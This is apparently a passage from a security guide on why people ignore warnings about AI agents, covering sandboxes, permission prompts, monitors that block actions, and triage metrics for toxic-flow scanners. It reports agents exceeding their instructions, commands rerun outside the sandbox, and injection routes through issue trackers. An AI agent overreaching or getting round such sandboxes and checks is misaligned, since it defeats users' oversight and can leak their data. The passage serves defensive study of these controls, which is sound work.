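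Whether people act on warnings also depends on how much complying interrupts their work. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found the same problem with sandboxes, which limit the files a command can touch. Sandboxes sometimes blocked legitimate work such as running tests or building a project. The agent program then offered to run the command again without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers users turned the sandbox off altogether. They could do this just to get their work done, even if they believed the danger was real.

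A fix that leaves the tool in place avoids some of this. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a way to limit which repository content reaches an agent, so the owner can keep using the agent there. The method is meant to supplement filters that look for malicious wording. GitHub Next warns that those filters can produce so many false positives that the system becomes unusable.

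To learn why people ignore warnings, a team can ask whoever closes a finding to mark it "wrong" or "right, but the fix isn't worth it". People will answer more honestly if they can also choose "not checked".

### Fewer warnings

If harmless warnings wear people out, removing them should make people more alert to the rest. The August 2026 experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* allows a rough test of this. Participants supervised an agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each of the 18. Another saw only 10 that a model had picked out, including all 7 overreaching ones, so it saw 3 harmless prompts instead of 11.

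The group with fewer prompts approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the other group, so there is no sign that fewer prompts made people stricter. A third group wrote its own rules and got 10.9 prompts on average. It approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions it was asked about, but this figure is less comparable because its members saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about.

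Participants finished the whole study in about 11 minutes, and habituation may take longer to develop. In Anthropic's study, the refusal rate was lowest after 50 prompts. Cutting a list from 200 findings to 20 could therefore help even if cutting 18 prompts to 10 does not, but nobody has tested this with scan reports.

Fewer warnings also mean more misses. Anthropic published figures for an early version of auto mode, which has a fast first filter and a slower second check on whatever the filter flags. The second check reduced the false alarm rate on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

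If one call in a thousand were an attempt to leak data, then in every 10,000 calls the second check would spare users about 809 false alarms and miss 0.4 more attempts. Most people would accept that trade. But a team that removes findings should calculate both numbers, because it will notice the drop in false alarms right away and may never learn of the extra misses.

### Warnings when a server is added

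Just before installation seems a good time to warn an owner about a new server, because the owner doesn't yet depend on it and is already making a decision about it. The 39% rejection rate for plans gives this some support, since a plan also comes before the work. However, people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to security.

Earlier research on similar warnings, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens that appear when they install an app. *skills registry threat models* (2026) argues, without measurements, that users click through reflexively when a dialog asks them whether to trust each project before opening it. One click can also approve more than the user realizes, because some formats let a skill list tools that the agent will treat as already approved while the skill is active.

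A warning at this point should therefore appear only when the new server changes the owner's exposure, for example by completing a flow in a setup that had none. The four-server setup already has 504 flows, so its owner would learn nothing new from a general warning about toxic flows. It would be more useful to warn that anyone who can file a ticket in the issue tracker can put text in front of an agent that reads private repositories.

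### Naming a specific fix

The evidence is encouraging but thin. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a program called ConLeash. The "Always Allow" button ordinarily gives a tool unrestricted permission, but ConLeash limits that permission to a stated boundary, such as a particular resource. The 16 participants used the button more often with ConLeash, and every permission they granted with it was limited. The program made the button safer for people who were going to press it anyway, so it improved security without persuading anyone to read more carefully.

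A scanner could similarly offer to restrict the GitHub token to public repositories, instead of reporting that three roles are present. Nobody has measured how many owners would accept.

People may apply only the fix a warning suggests, even if most of the flows remain. The scanner should show how many flows would remain after a suggested fix, and rescan once the owner applies it. If the fix changes a tool's description, the owner should also check that the tool's behavior has changed.

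### Failing the build

A failed build is the hardest warning to ignore because the team can't release its code until someone responds. No published study has examined what developers do after a toxic-flow finding fails a build, so the nearest evidence comes from programs that block an agent's actions.

Blocking works well as long as it stays on. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues used their monitor to block actions that would complete a forbidden flow or whose history it could not establish. The share of attacks that took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

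People often remove such controls, though. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. It also found that 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance. Many of those rules allow any Python or Node program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. The equivalent for a scanner is a policy file that ignores TF001. A developer facing a release deadline can add that line in a few seconds, and it stays in effect until someone removes it.

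How people react probably depends on how much a false alarm disrupts their work. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to do the job, so a mistaken block leads to one retry. A failed build takes up a person's time, often at a bad moment. It makes sense to fail builds only for new findings that someone has confirmed, or for a narrow class of findings that are nearly always correct, and to report the rest as warnings. The team can then count the suppressions people add within a day of a failed build to see whether most failures end in one.

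### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

An owner can sensibly decide that the time it takes to read warnings is worth more than the protection. Suppose checking a finding costs $50, 2% of findings would lead to a successful attack within a year, and an attack costs $1,000. The expected loss is $20 per finding, so the owner saves money by ignoring all of them, even if every fix is free.

But a typical loss is a poor guide to the average loss. If 1 attack in 50 costs $500,000 and the other figures stay the same, the average attack costs $10,980 and the expected loss is about $220 per finding, more than four times the cost of checking it. An owner who ignores 200 such findings in a year still has a 92% chance of avoiding a large loss, and without one will feel that ignoring them was right.

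Losses from agents can be permanent. Zhong and colleagues studied incidents and demonstrated attacks, and 40% of those with known recoverability could not be fully undone. A leaked credential, for example, can't be made secret again. In 8% of the cases where they could tell what the user knew, the user never noticed the harm. These were typically silent credential leaks that security researchers had reported. People are more likely to publish dramatic cases, so the figures don't measure how often such losses happen or what share of ordinary accidents is permanent.

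The argument for ignoring findings also depends on each one needing its own check, but a single setting can close hundreds of flows. If the private data belongs to customers, a leak may harm them rather than the owner who saved the half hour. Ignoring a long list of findings is quite reasonable for a hobby project, but much harder to defend when the agent can read other people's records and nobody has looked for a setting that would close most of the flows.

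### Measures a team can keep

A team can find out whether its own triage works by keeping a few simple numbers.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share acted on | Findings that led to a change, divided by all findings | Someone changes the wording and the risk stays |
| Share decided | Findings that someone fixed, accepted with a reason or rejected after checking, divided by all findings | People choose "wrong" to clear the list |
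| Time to decision | Median days from the first report to a recorded decision, counting undecided findings as still waiting | The team leaves out the undecided ones |
| Suppressions past their date | Active suppressions that have expired or have no date, divided by all active suppressions | Someone extends every date at once |
| Planted findings noticed | Test findings that someone investigates, divided by those planted | People learn to recognize the tests |

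Suppose a scanner reports 40 findings in a quarter. The team fixes 10, accepts the risk of 6 with a reason, rejects 8 after checking them, and never looks at the other 16. The share acted on is 25% and the share decided is 60%. The share acted on is low partly because the scanner got some findings wrong. Only the share decided isolates the 16 findings that the team failed to review.

The median time to decision can also mislead if it leaves out undecided findings. The 24 decided findings might have a median of 6 days. With the 16 undecided findings included, the median falls between the 20th and 21st fastest of all 40, which could easily be 35 days.

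Of these measures, only planted findings test attention directly, as the dangerous command did in Anthropic's study. Someone adds a harmless server to a copy of the setup that contains only dummy data, so the next scan reports a new flow, then waits to see who investigates and how soon. A handful of tests gives only a rough estimate. If people notice 8 of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. But if they notice none, even a few tests suggest a serious problem with the team's triage.
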